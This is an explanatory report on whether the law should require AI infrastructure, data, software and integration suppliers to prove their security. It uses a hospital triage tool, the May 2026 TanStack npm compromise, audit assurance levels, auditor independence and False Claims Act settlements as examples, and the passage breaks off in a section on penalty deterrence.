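# Mandatory security assurance for suppliers of AI infrastructure, data, software and integration services

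## AI suppliers and the ways their security can be checked

An organisation that runs an AI system relies on other organisations for nearly all of it. The AI supply chain consists of these organisations and the components they provide, from chips and cloud services to data, models, software and installation. An attacker who breaks into any one of them can reach the organisation running the system. Supplier assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a supplier meets stated security requirements. Much of it is voluntary, and many buyers skip it. *Secure your supply chain*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that only a small fraction of UK businesses assess the risks that their immediate suppliers pose. Governments, buyers and suppliers disagree about whether the law should require suppliers to prove their security, who should check it and what tests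 they should use.

### A hospital and its suppliers

A hospital might buy an AI triage tool that reads a nurse's notes on a new patient and suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. The hospital signs one contract, with an integrator that assembles the tool and connects it to the hospital's records, but most of the tool comes from other suppliers. The integrator rents a language model from an AI company, runs the tool on a cloud provider's computers, licenses old triage records from a data company to tune and test the tool, and builds the screens from open-source packages, which are free code that anyone may use.

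Each of the four kinds of AI supplier needs different security checks. Infrastructure suppliers provide the chips, servers and cloud services that everything else runs on, so an intruder there may be able to read or alter any of it. Data suppliers provide the records that shape or test the tool, and someone who tampers with them could teach the tool to rank chest pain too low. Software suppliers provide code and, as the term is used here, models, because a model also reaches the integrator as a file or service that somebody else built. Integration suppliers put the parts together and connect them to the buyer's systems. In the example, the integrator does this and probably holds passwords to the patient records.

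A hospital that uses an AI system can read the contract, use the interface and monitor the traffic leaving its network, but it cannot see which version of the model answered a request, who at the data company edited the records, or whether the machine that built last week's update had been compromised. It can ask the integrator, but the integrator has the same problem with its own suppliers. Software packages make this worse because each one tends to depend on others. The Cyber Express, a news site owned by the security vendor Cyble, wrote in a June 2026 article on NCSC guidance about this problem that one application may rely on dozens or even hundreds of outside packages, some of which its developers never knowingly chose.

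### The TanStack compromise of May 2026

TanStack is an open-source project whose packages help developers build web applications. An integrator might use packages like these for the triage tool's screens. Developers download them from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions there, two for each of 42 TanStack packages. TanStack's *Postmortem*, published the same day, traces the attack almost minute by minute.

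On 10 May, the attacker copied one of TanStack's code repositories and renamed the copy so that searches for copies would miss it. The next morning, the attacker proposed a change to the original. TanStack's repository ran an automatic size check on such proposals without waiting for a maintainer's approval, and the check executed the proposed code. That code planted tampered files in a cache, a store of downloaded files that TanStack's release process also used. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, so that it appeared to change nothing.

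Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release process. The process loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's code. The code searched the machine's memory for a short-lived token that identifies TanStack's release process to npm, and used it to publish directly to npm. TanStack's own publishing step never ran because the malware had broken the tests that come before it. A second accepted fix set off a second round six minutes after the first. The attacker had not stolen any maintainer's password or altered the release instructions.

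Installing one of these versions also ran the malware. It looked for passwords and keys to cloud accounts, code repositories and other machines, and sent them out over an encrypted messaging network. It also looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same infection. *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, rates the severity 9.6 out of 10 and advises treating every machine that installed an affected version as compromised.

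An outside researcher posted a full analysis about half an hour after the first malicious versions appeared. TanStack had no alarm of its own. It then scanned all 295 of its packages to assess the damage, but npm's rules prevented it from withdrawing most of the bad versions because other packages depended on them. TanStack had to ask npm to remove them, so they stayed installable for hours longer. TanStack also acknowledged that it was lucky the malware broke the tests, because a quieter attack might have run for hours before anyone noticed.

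None of the techniques was new. A researcher had described the cache attack in 2024, and the attacker copied the memory-reading script from a March 2025 attack, including the comment crediting its source. TanStack admitted that it had never audited the workflows that let the attacker in, although they used a "long-known dangerous" pattern. A competent assessor with a written test could have found the weakness before the attack, but nobody had a duty to check for it, and the project gives its code away. TanStack rewrote the faulty workflow that evening, and heise online's *After cyberattacks* later reported that the project was considering limits on code proposals from outsiders.

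The attack was part of a wider campaign that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. NHS England's *Supply Chain Attack Affecting Numerous npm and PyPI Packages*, an alert of 12 May, lists packages from both TanStack and the model developer Mistral AI, so the campaign reached the same kind of supplier that the hospital's integrator rents from. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, described the alert as the first from a government on the campaign. The Cyber Express, a news site, reported that malicious code had appeared in packages used across NHS software projects, with limited damage. It is the only source for that claim, as NHS England reported no infection in its alert.

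### What OpenAI disclosed and what its customers could verify

OpenAI was among the victims of the TanStack attack. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, the company said that the malware had reached two employee devices. From there the attacker got into a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI said that the attacker took "limited credential material" from these repositories but no other information or code. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials.

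The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. A signing certificate lets a computer confirm that an app comes from its stated maker, so a thief could try to use one to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as real. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. It had done the same weeks earlier, after attackers hijacked another npm package, Axios. OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise* gave 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack, as the date when older Mac apps would lose support.

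After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started to install new protections, including a setting that blocks developers' machines from installing very recent package versions. Outsiders often catch malicious versions within hours, so even a short wait keeps many of them out. OpenAI says the new settings would have blocked the TanStack download, but the rollout was still under way and had not reached the two devices.

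Suppose the hospital's triage tool had run on a model rented from OpenAI. The hospital could have confirmed rather little of this for itself.

| What OpenAI stated | What a customer could check |
|---|---|
| The malware reached two employee devices | Nothing; only OpenAI holds the records |
| The attacker took only limited credentials | Nothing; OpenAI did not list the credentials or the repositories |
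| Nobody accessed user data | Its own account for odd activity, but not access from inside OpenAI |
| Nobody altered published software | The signature on its own copy, which identifies the signer but does not prove the code clean |
| OpenAI replaced its certificates | The signature on the updated app |
| An outside firm helped to investigate | Nothing; OpenAI did not name the firm or publish its findings |

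None of this suggests that OpenAI's account is false. But the reliability of a "no evidence" finding depends on the logs and the people who read them, and a customer could examine neither. Grafana Labs, another victim, disclosed a little more. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* names Mandiant as the investigator, describes the access Mandiant had to Grafana Labs' logs, and quotes Mandiant's conclusion that there was "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in the code delivered to users. Readers therefore know who reached the conclusion, although they still receive it through Grafana Labs.

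The hospital would also have wanted to know whether the integrator installed an affected TanStack version on 11 May. Sharma argues in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that a supplier's statement covers the supplier's environment and leaves the customer to document its own. OSV describes a simple check, in which the user downloads the package without running it and looks for a particular line and a particular file. Only someone who knows which packages and versions the tool contains can use this check. A bill of materials, which is a structured list of a product's components, would give the hospital that information.

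Provenance is a verifiable record of where a component came from and what was done to it. A hospital that required it for every package would still have received the malicious TanStack versions. SecurityBrief US reported an analysis by the security firm NCC Group, which found that these versions carried valid provenance records at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a published scale for the protection of software builds. The records were accurate because TanStack's real release process had produced the packages, with the attacker's code running inside it.

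### From requirement to certificate

Assessors work in steps from a general aim to a formal statement. Suppose the hospital's requirement is that the integrator keep malicious packages off the machines that build the triage tool. A control is a measure that the supplier takes to meet a requirement. In this example, the integrator uses the setting that OpenAI was rolling out and has its machines refuse any package version less than seven days old.

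The assessor then needs an assessment objective, a statement that can be judged true or false, such as "Every machine that builds the tool refuses package versions less than seven days old." To test it, the assessor picks some machines and tries to install a harmless package published that morning. The settings files and the logs of refused installations are the evidence. The assessor uses them to reach a finding on whether the integrator has met the objective. If the findings across the whole standard are good enough, the integrator receives a certificate with a date and a scope, which is the list of systems it covers.

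A certificate can miss a weakness in several ways. An assessor who read only OpenAI's plans in early May would have found the right control in them, even though at least two machines lacked it. Testing real machines is better, but the result depends on the sample. If one machine in twenty lacks the setting, an assessor who tests twenty at random still has about a 36% chance of missing every faulty one (0.95^20). The result also depends on when the test takes place. A test on any date could have caught TanStack's long-standing weakness, but OpenAI's gap was due to close when the rollout finished, so an annual assessment could easily have missed it. The scope may also leave out the part that fails, as it would if the integrator's certificate covered its offices but not its build machines.

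### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, the supplier checks its own security and often signs a statement of compliance. It knows its systems better than an outside assessor could, but it also has a strong incentive to give itself a pass.

The buyer can check instead, by sending a questionnaire, demanding documents or writing a right of inspection into the contract. A hospital, for example, has good reason to check, since its patients bear the harm if a supplier's security fails, but it rarely has the staff to do so and has little bargaining power over a large cloud provider. Such a provider also could not let thousands of customers inspect its data centres one after another.

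An independent assessment comes from a body that is neither the supplier nor the buyer. Its main appeal is that one assessment can serve many buyers. The firm that OpenAI hired in May was also an outsider, but it investigated a single incident at the supplier's request, and OpenAI did not present its work as an assessment against a standard that customers could read.

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service or organisation meets a standard. People tend to confuse it with accreditation, which is official recognition that the assessor or laboratory is competent and impartial. Accreditation matters because an independent body may be careless, or too friendly with the suppliers who pay it. If an integrator shows a hospital a certificate, the hospital should ask whether the body that issued it is accredited for that standard. If it is, the hospital has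 grounds to trust the assessor's work, but no evidence about the integrator's security beyond what the assessor found.

### Three ways to make assurance mandatory

Suppliers can undergo any of these checks voluntarily. The NCSC, for example, urges large organisations to require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification of defences against common attacks, but does not compel them to do so. A government that wants to make assurance mandatory can attach the obligation at three points, and its choice determines which of the hospital's suppliers are affected.

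A government can make security assurance a condition of selling a product, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does for software and connected devices. Such a rule could cover the integrator, the model company and the cloud provider, whoever their customers are. It is a poor fit for TanStack, which doesn't sell anything to the integrator.

A public body can also use its power as a customer to make assurance a condition of its contracts. A supplier that dislikes the terms can turn down the work. CMMC, the US defence department's programme for checking its contractors' security, works this way. A public hospital could set a similar condition for its integrator. The condition would reach the model company and the data company only through flow-down, a contract term that requires a supplier to impose the same condition on its own suppliers.

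The law can instead require the buyer, here the hospital, to satisfy itself about its suppliers' security before it uses the tool. Sharma's argument starts with the buyer, since the EU's AI Act places obligations on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Regulators can enforce such a duty without power over a supplier abroad. But the buyer has the least information about the supplier's security, and unless suppliers are required to answer its questions, a hospital may end up filing statements it cannot test.

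There are four positions in the debate over which of these powers to use and how. Some people want an independent body to assess suppliers before they may sell or win contracts. Others would let suppliers assess themselves and make them legally liable for false statements. Advocates of continuous evidence want machine-readable proof at short intervals that controls are working, instead of a certificate that can go out of date between audits. A fourth group would restrict suppliers because of who owns or can influence them, whether or not their products have failed a test.

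## The case for compulsory independent assessment

A hospital cannot see how secure its suppliers are, so it has little reason to pay extra for the careful ones. Careless suppliers can claim to be secure, and patients bear much of the harm when the claim is false. Supporters of compulsory independent assessment therefore want the law to make suppliers pass an outside check against a common standard. They argue that the hospital could then trust the result, and suppliers could stop answering a separate questionnaire for every customer. Some parts of this argument are stronger than others, and they support different policies.

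### Why careful suppliers lose money

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes the underlying problem with the example of used cars. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price, and owners of good cars withdraw them from sale.

The same can happen to triage tools. Suppose a careful integrator spends $105,000 on each customer and a careless one spends $70,000. The hospital would pay $120,000 for a tool it knew to be secure and $80,000 for one it knew to be insecure. Both integrators call their tools secure, and the hospital cannot tell which one is. If it gives each claim an even chance of being true, it will offer $100,000, which is less than the careful integrator's costs. That integrator must cut its security or leave the market, even though the hospital would have paid $120,000 if it could identify the secure tool.

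Buyers know something about suppliers' security because they hear about past breaches and ask other customers. But reputation only works if people can trace a failure to the supplier that caused it, and many breaches never become public. Even when OpenAI disclosed the TanStack attack, its customers could verify little of its account. Buyers therefore still lack information about suppliers' security, though how much they lack varies by supplier.

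The careless integrator also gains $20,000 on each sale by calling its tool secure, because it could charge only $80,000 if it described the tool honestly. If customers have a 5% chance of discovering the truth, the false claim is profitable on average unless discovery costs the integrator more than $400,000 ($20,000 divided by 0.05). Legal liability is meant to raise that cost, and independent assessment is meant to make discovery more likely. Assessment can also catch suppliers that mislead customers unintentionally.

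Hidden information is a reason to create a trustworthy certificate, but a government needs a further reason to make it compulsory. If such a certificate were available at a reasonable price, the careful integrator would buy it voluntarily, and the hospital would grow suspicious of any supplier without it.

### Losses that fall on other people

A further reason for compulsory assessment is that neither the hospital nor its supplier suffers all the harm from a breach. Patients suffer if their records leak or the triage tool gives their chest pain too low a priority. Other organisations can suffer too, as when the TanStack malware used each victim's access to infect the packages that the victim maintained.

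Suppose a breach would cost a hospital $200,000 and everyone else $800,000, and a control costing $10,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. The control would save society an expected $20,000 a year, but only $4,000 of that would go to the hospital, so the hospital has no financial reason to pay for it. A legal minimum would close this gap, but better information about suppliers would not, because the hospital in this example already has all the information it needs.

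Losses to third parties are the strongest ground for compulsion. This argument applies with more force to a triage tool than to a tool that plans the canteen menu, so it favours rules that vary with the possible harm. It does not settle who should do the checking, because a law could require a security control and accept the supplier's signed statement that it is in place. The case for an outside assessor also depends on the supplier's incentive to overstate its security.

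### One assessment in place of many questionnaires

If 200 hospitals each send a questionnaire to the same 50 suppliers, the suppliers must answer 10,000 questionnaires. With a common scheme, they would need only 50 assessments, one each. The saving disappears if the hospitals keep sending questionnaires, as they probably will when a certificate doesn't cover something they care about.

Whether an independent audit saves a supplier money also depends on its price. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, loosely estimate that even their lightest audit of a leading AI company could cost $300,000. If a questionnaire costs a supplier $1,000 to answer, that audit would have to replace 300 of them to pay for itself. A large model company might have that many customers sending questionnaires, but a small data company probably doesn't, especially as the NCSC found that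 few UK businesses assess their suppliers at all.

A common test can also leave suppliers with the same weaknesses. Two hundred hospitals that write their own questions will together ask about many different weaknesses, although most will write poor questions. If a single standard omits the kind of cache attack that hit TanStack, every certified supplier may be vulnerable to it, and attackers can find the omission by reading the standard.

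It is still mostly an assumption that outside assessment makes AI systems safer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested an assessment method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool, and included interviews with six experts about the method. The assessments revealed problems specific to each system. But two pilots without a comparison group cannot show that assessed systems do better afterwards, and the paper does not claim that good processes cause good outcomes.

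### What an assessment law has to settle

A requirement for "independent assessment" can be strict or nearly meaningless, depending on how the law defines it. One example is Illinois, which in July 2026 became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, as the law firm Skadden explained in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The law must first define whom it covers. Illinois covers companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and earned over $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the hospital example, this might include the model company but would leave out the data company and the integrator, which holds the passwords to the patient records.

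The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the act's requirements for a safety framework, the document in which the developer explains how it manages severe risks. This differs from testing a list of security controls, so a developer could comply while one of its build machines remained exposed.

An assessor also needs access. Illinois requires the developer to hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

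If assessment is compulsory, someone must decide who is qualified to do it. Illinois requires assessors to be independent and have suitable experience. California has created a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their conduct. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have a government official license "independent verification organizations" and oversee their work. Licensing gives the government the most control over quality, but it could leave suppliers waiting for a few approved firms.

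A failed assessment must have consequences. The usual ones are a deadline for repairs, a public notice, or exclusion from sale. Under the federal draft, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), assessors would send their reports to the licensing official. They could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to do so if a catastrophe seemed imminent. Suppliers also need a way to appeal, since an assessor's mistake could shut them out of a market. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a report but give it no influence over the conclusions.

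Finally, Illinois caps its fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also about what Brundage and colleagues expect a thorough audit to cost, so the fine alone gives a developer little financial reason to comply.

### Other American proposals

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, surveyed the American plans in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* and grouped them according to their design. Some would require audits for particular uses of AI. Others would build a market of verification organisations, create a single testing body, give a government agency the power to approve systems before release, or place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

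California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems, and the other creates a registry of auditors. Neither requires companies to hire an assessor, but a CDT researcher told the trade publication CIO Dive that the laws could be a first step towards required audits. OpenAI welcomed the laws and said it would prefer a federal requirement. Virginia's legislature ordered only a study, due on 1 November 2026. Under the General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, the study also covers a possible licensing scheme. In New York, a bill introduced in July would add third-party verification to the state's existing law on AI developers.

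The federal draft goes furthest and would require audits of large frontier developers twice a year. It would expire after three years, and until then it would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. That could cancel the Illinois audits, which are not due to begin until January 2028.

CDT supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change how employers behaved. In its companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, CDT adds that researchers still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to.

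This second warning applies more to tests of how a model behaves than to ordinary security checks. An assessor can test a build machine's settings directly, but no comparable test can show that a model will never give dangerous advice. Most of the American proposals concern model developers and catastrophic risks, so they concentrate on behavioural tests, which are harder, and leave out most of the hospital's suppliers.

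### Section 1513 and the US defence department

Congress has passed one law that deals directly with the security of AI suppliers. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, directs the defence department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The department must then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

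The duty applies to any organisation that has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. The protected technology includes source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, and the software used to evaluate the system. If a military hospital bought the triage tool, the integrator would be a covered entity, but the data company would not be if it dealt only with the integrator. Even so, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the requirements to affect companies deep in the supply chain.

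The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Requirements must be proportionate to the risk, and the strictest should offer protection similar to that of national security systems. As far as feasible, the department must build the framework as an extension of existing programmes, including CMMC.

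Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. This gives officials a legal reason to set weaker requirements. They might reject an expensive assessment that delays a useful system by six months, and the section sets no limit on acceptable delay.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) does not itself require an outside assessor. Contractors have to implement good practices, but whether anyone independent checks them depends on the section's link to CMMC. That link weakened in July 2026, when the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made independent assessments common.

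The department owed Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) confirms that date and notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* later observed that the June date had passed but did not say whether the department had filed the report. The lack of a published report does not prove that the department missed the deadline, because Section 1513 requires it to send the report to the congressional defence committees but not to publish anything. The American law therefore provides a legal basis for requirements but, as yet, no evidence about whether they work.

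Political support for compulsion is also uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that an executive order of 2 June rejected the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development. In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements for large defence AI contractors, but *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the accompanying guidance as voluntary.

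### The Cyber Resilience Act's routes to market

The EU has tried to reserve outside assessment for the products where failure would do the most damage. The main duties of its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, apply from 11 December 2027. Every manufacturer must meet the act's security requirements, but how they prove compliance depends on the product.

Most manufacturers can assess their own products. They test the product, prepare technical documents, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The European Commission has estimated that about 90% of products fall into this default group.

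The act divides "important" products into two classes. Class I includes web browsers, password managers and operating systems. Their makers can assess the products themselves if they fully apply a recognised European standard or an approved equivalent. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them. Class II includes firewalls and the software that keeps customers' programs apart on a shared cloud server. These products need outside assessment even if their makers follow a standard. A short list of "critical" products, such as smartcards, may eventually need a certificate under an EU scheme. Until then, their makers must use the outside assessment routes open to class II.

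An outside body can examine a sample of the product, and the manufacturer must then show that what it sells matches the sample. Alternatively, the body can assess the manufacturer's whole quality system for design, production and testing. The second route suits software that changes every week, because the assessor does not have to approve each version.

This design fits the argument about outside losses better than a single rule for everyone would. Its weakness for AI is that a product's class depends on its main function, not on who uses it. The Cyber Resilience Act does not list AI models as a separate class, so a model that helps to rank emergency patients could get the same treatment as one that writes birthday cards. The triage model might even be exempt, because the act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules. The AI Act's assessment procedure generally applies to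 products which that act classes as high-risk, but the maker of an important or critical product cannot use self-assessment under that procedure to avoid an outside check required by the Cyber Resilience Act.

### How much assurance an assessment gives

Independent assessments can differ greatly in depth. One assessor might spend three weeks questioning a model, while another spends years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of a report know how deep the assessment was. The audits they describe cover information security as well as misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms.

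| Level | Length | Main access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's outputs, selected documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
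| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware from suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that the designers did not foresee | Several million dollars a year |

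At AAL-1, assessors largely believe what the company tells them. They may find that a policy is missing, but not that staff ignore it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use. The two levels above that are designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

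Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year with heavy investment.

The case for compulsion rests partly on suppliers overstating their security, but the affordable levels are poor at detecting deliberate deception. A compulsory AAL-1 audit would mostly catch honest mistakes and obvious neglect, which could still be worthwhile, as TanStack's unaudited workflows suggest. But a hospital should not treat an AAL-1 report on its rented model as evidence about the model company as a whole, let alone about that company's suppliers. Even AAL-3 can miss tampered hardware and unknown flaws in open-source code.

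The cost estimates are for audits of leading AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues call them very uncertain. A simpler check of a small integrator should cost less. If it doesn't, a legal requirement might drive small suppliers out of the market and leave hospitals with less choice.

### When the supplier pays the assessor

An outside assessor hired by a supplier has a reason to please it, because the supplier can give more work to a lenient assessor and replace one who writes a bad report. The supplier can also steer the assessment away from weak areas. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complained that companies either evaluate their own AI systems or select the outsiders who do. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to handle accreditation and funding.

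The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped to design its controls. Desai runs an assessment company that would benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

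Evaluators have suggested rules of their own. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them or have other significant business with them, and that payment should never depend on the findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues that a related standard from the same group is too weak and that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator may also soften a report to be invited back, even if the fee is fixed. Bak-Coleman illustrates these arguments about incentives with an invented case, so they do not establish how often evaluators give in to these incentives.

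There is much better evidence from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports their two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

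Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. In response, plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the choice of auditor.

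The same conflict of interest arises when an AI supplier picks and pays its assessor, because the supplier has as much influence over the result as a Gujarati factory did. The size of the effect may differ, however. The researchers changed several things together, so their main comparison does not separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat measurements. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish serious polluters, and an honest report on an AI supplier might change nothing if no one acts on it.

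The larger difference is in measurement. A second technician can check an emissions reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but security has no equivalent reading. An assessor can repeat a narrow test, such as whether a build machine rejects new packages, provided that the supplier has not changed the machine in the meantime. A broad judgement that a company manages its risks well would be much harder to check.

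Random assignment would also need a pool of assessors who can replace one another. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and a model company could reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen firm access to its weights. A regulator could start with central payment and repeat tests, which require fewer assessors, and add random assignment once enough assessors are accredited. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the supplier to pay the assessor only at AAL-3 and above. The Gujarat results suggest the conflict of interest is serious enough to address at the lower levels too, where most compulsory assessments would take place.

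## The case for self-assessment, legal liability and voluntary schemes

Central payment and repeat tests would probably make outside assessors more honest but also make assessment more expensive. Opponents of compulsory assessment think it already costs too much. Many would let suppliers assess themselves and sign a statement of the result, with heavy penalties if the statement is false. Others prefer voluntary agreements, at least until there are enough competent assessors.

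### What suppliers object to

An assessor's fee takes a larger share of revenue from a small supplier than from a large one. A $50,000 assessment would take 5% of yearly revenue from a data company that brings in $1 million, but only 0.05% from a cloud provider that brings in $100 million. The data company may decide to turn away customers who demand a certificate.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) collects complaints from companies that sell to the US government. One small manufacturer called outside assessment its largest cost and the one with "the least direct return". It argued that an assessment only confirms work the company has already done, and that the money would do more good spent on training, monitoring or backups. Another company said assessors reach different conclusions about the same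 system, so it spends money preparing for their preferences instead of fixing known weaknesses.

A healthcare company said that the defence rules require approved encryption modules, which makers of medical devices generally do not support. Modifying a device can void its warranty or regulatory approval, and in many cases nobody sells a compliant replacement. The hospital might have the same problem. Another company warned that overly prescriptive rules can keep out newer technology that would improve security.

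These companies have an interest in paying less, and self-assessment would solve only some of their problems. It would remove the assessor's fee and arguments with the assessor, but an honest supplier would still have to pay for encryption, paperwork and perhaps a consultant to explain the rules. Self-assessment would not update an old standard either, because suppliers would score themselves against the same text. The manufacturer also assumes that companies would put the controls in place without expecting anyone to check.

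### How the False Claims Act works

Self-assessment works only if suppliers have a reason to tell the truth. For US government contractors, much of that reason comes from the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money.

Suppose a military hospital buys the triage tool under a contract that requires the integrator to implement the 110 controls in NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information. The integrator assesses itself, posts its score in a defence department database and invoices the hospital. If it knows that it has not met the security terms, and those terms matter to the government's decision to pay, each invoice can be a false claim, even if the tool works well and nobody has broken in. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge, so managers cannot protect themselves by refusing to check, but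 an honest mistake is not enough for liability.

The government may learn of the problem through an inspection or from a whistleblower. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. An employee who maintains the build machines may already know what an outside assessor would need weeks to discover. If the government wins, the supplier owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, though many companies settle for less.

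The threat of legal liability has mattered more since July 2026, when the defence department suspended its plans for wider outside certification. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a law firm's analysis, explains that contractors must still assess themselves and that inaccurate scores still expose them to liability under the False Claims Act. The department also still inspects some contractors itself.

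### LOGZONE and Honeywell

LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics support to the US Navy, gave itself a perfect score of 110 on a scale that starts at -203, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it -170 in 2024. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the resulting settlement, announced in June 2026. The government alleged that LOGZONE had lacked required controls from May 2021 to March 2025 while billing the Navy under two contracts. No court decided whether the company was liable.

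The Justice Department's announcement does not mention a break-in, so liability for false statements can apply before an attacker does any harm. But the government learned of the 280-point gap from its own assessors' inspection. The case supports penalties for false self-assessments and shows how badly wrong an unchecked one can be.

A whistleblower started the Honeywell case in March 2022. The government alleged that two of the company's networks did not meet the same standard between April 2020 and December 2023. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518.80, without admitting liability, under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), signed in August 2026. The total was 2.1 times the $972,628 in restitution it included. The whistleblower's share was $375,823, or about 18% of the total, and the company agreed to pay another $350,000 for her legal costs.

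The case took more than four years, and the alleged failures continued for 21 months after the whistleblower sued. Such suits begin under seal while the government investigates, so a supplier may not learn of the accusation for some time.

### When a penalty deters

A supplier that overstates its compliance saves S, the cost of the controls it leaves out, but faces a penalty F with probability q. If it cares only about money, it loses on average by making the false statement when the expected penalty exceeds the saving, or qF > S.

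Suppose the integrator would save $300,000 over the life of a contract and pay $2 million if caught. The penalty deters it only if the chance of being caught is above 15% ($300,000 divided by $2 million).

| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of a $2 million penalty | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400,000 | More than $1.5 million |
| 5% | $100,000 | More than $6 million |
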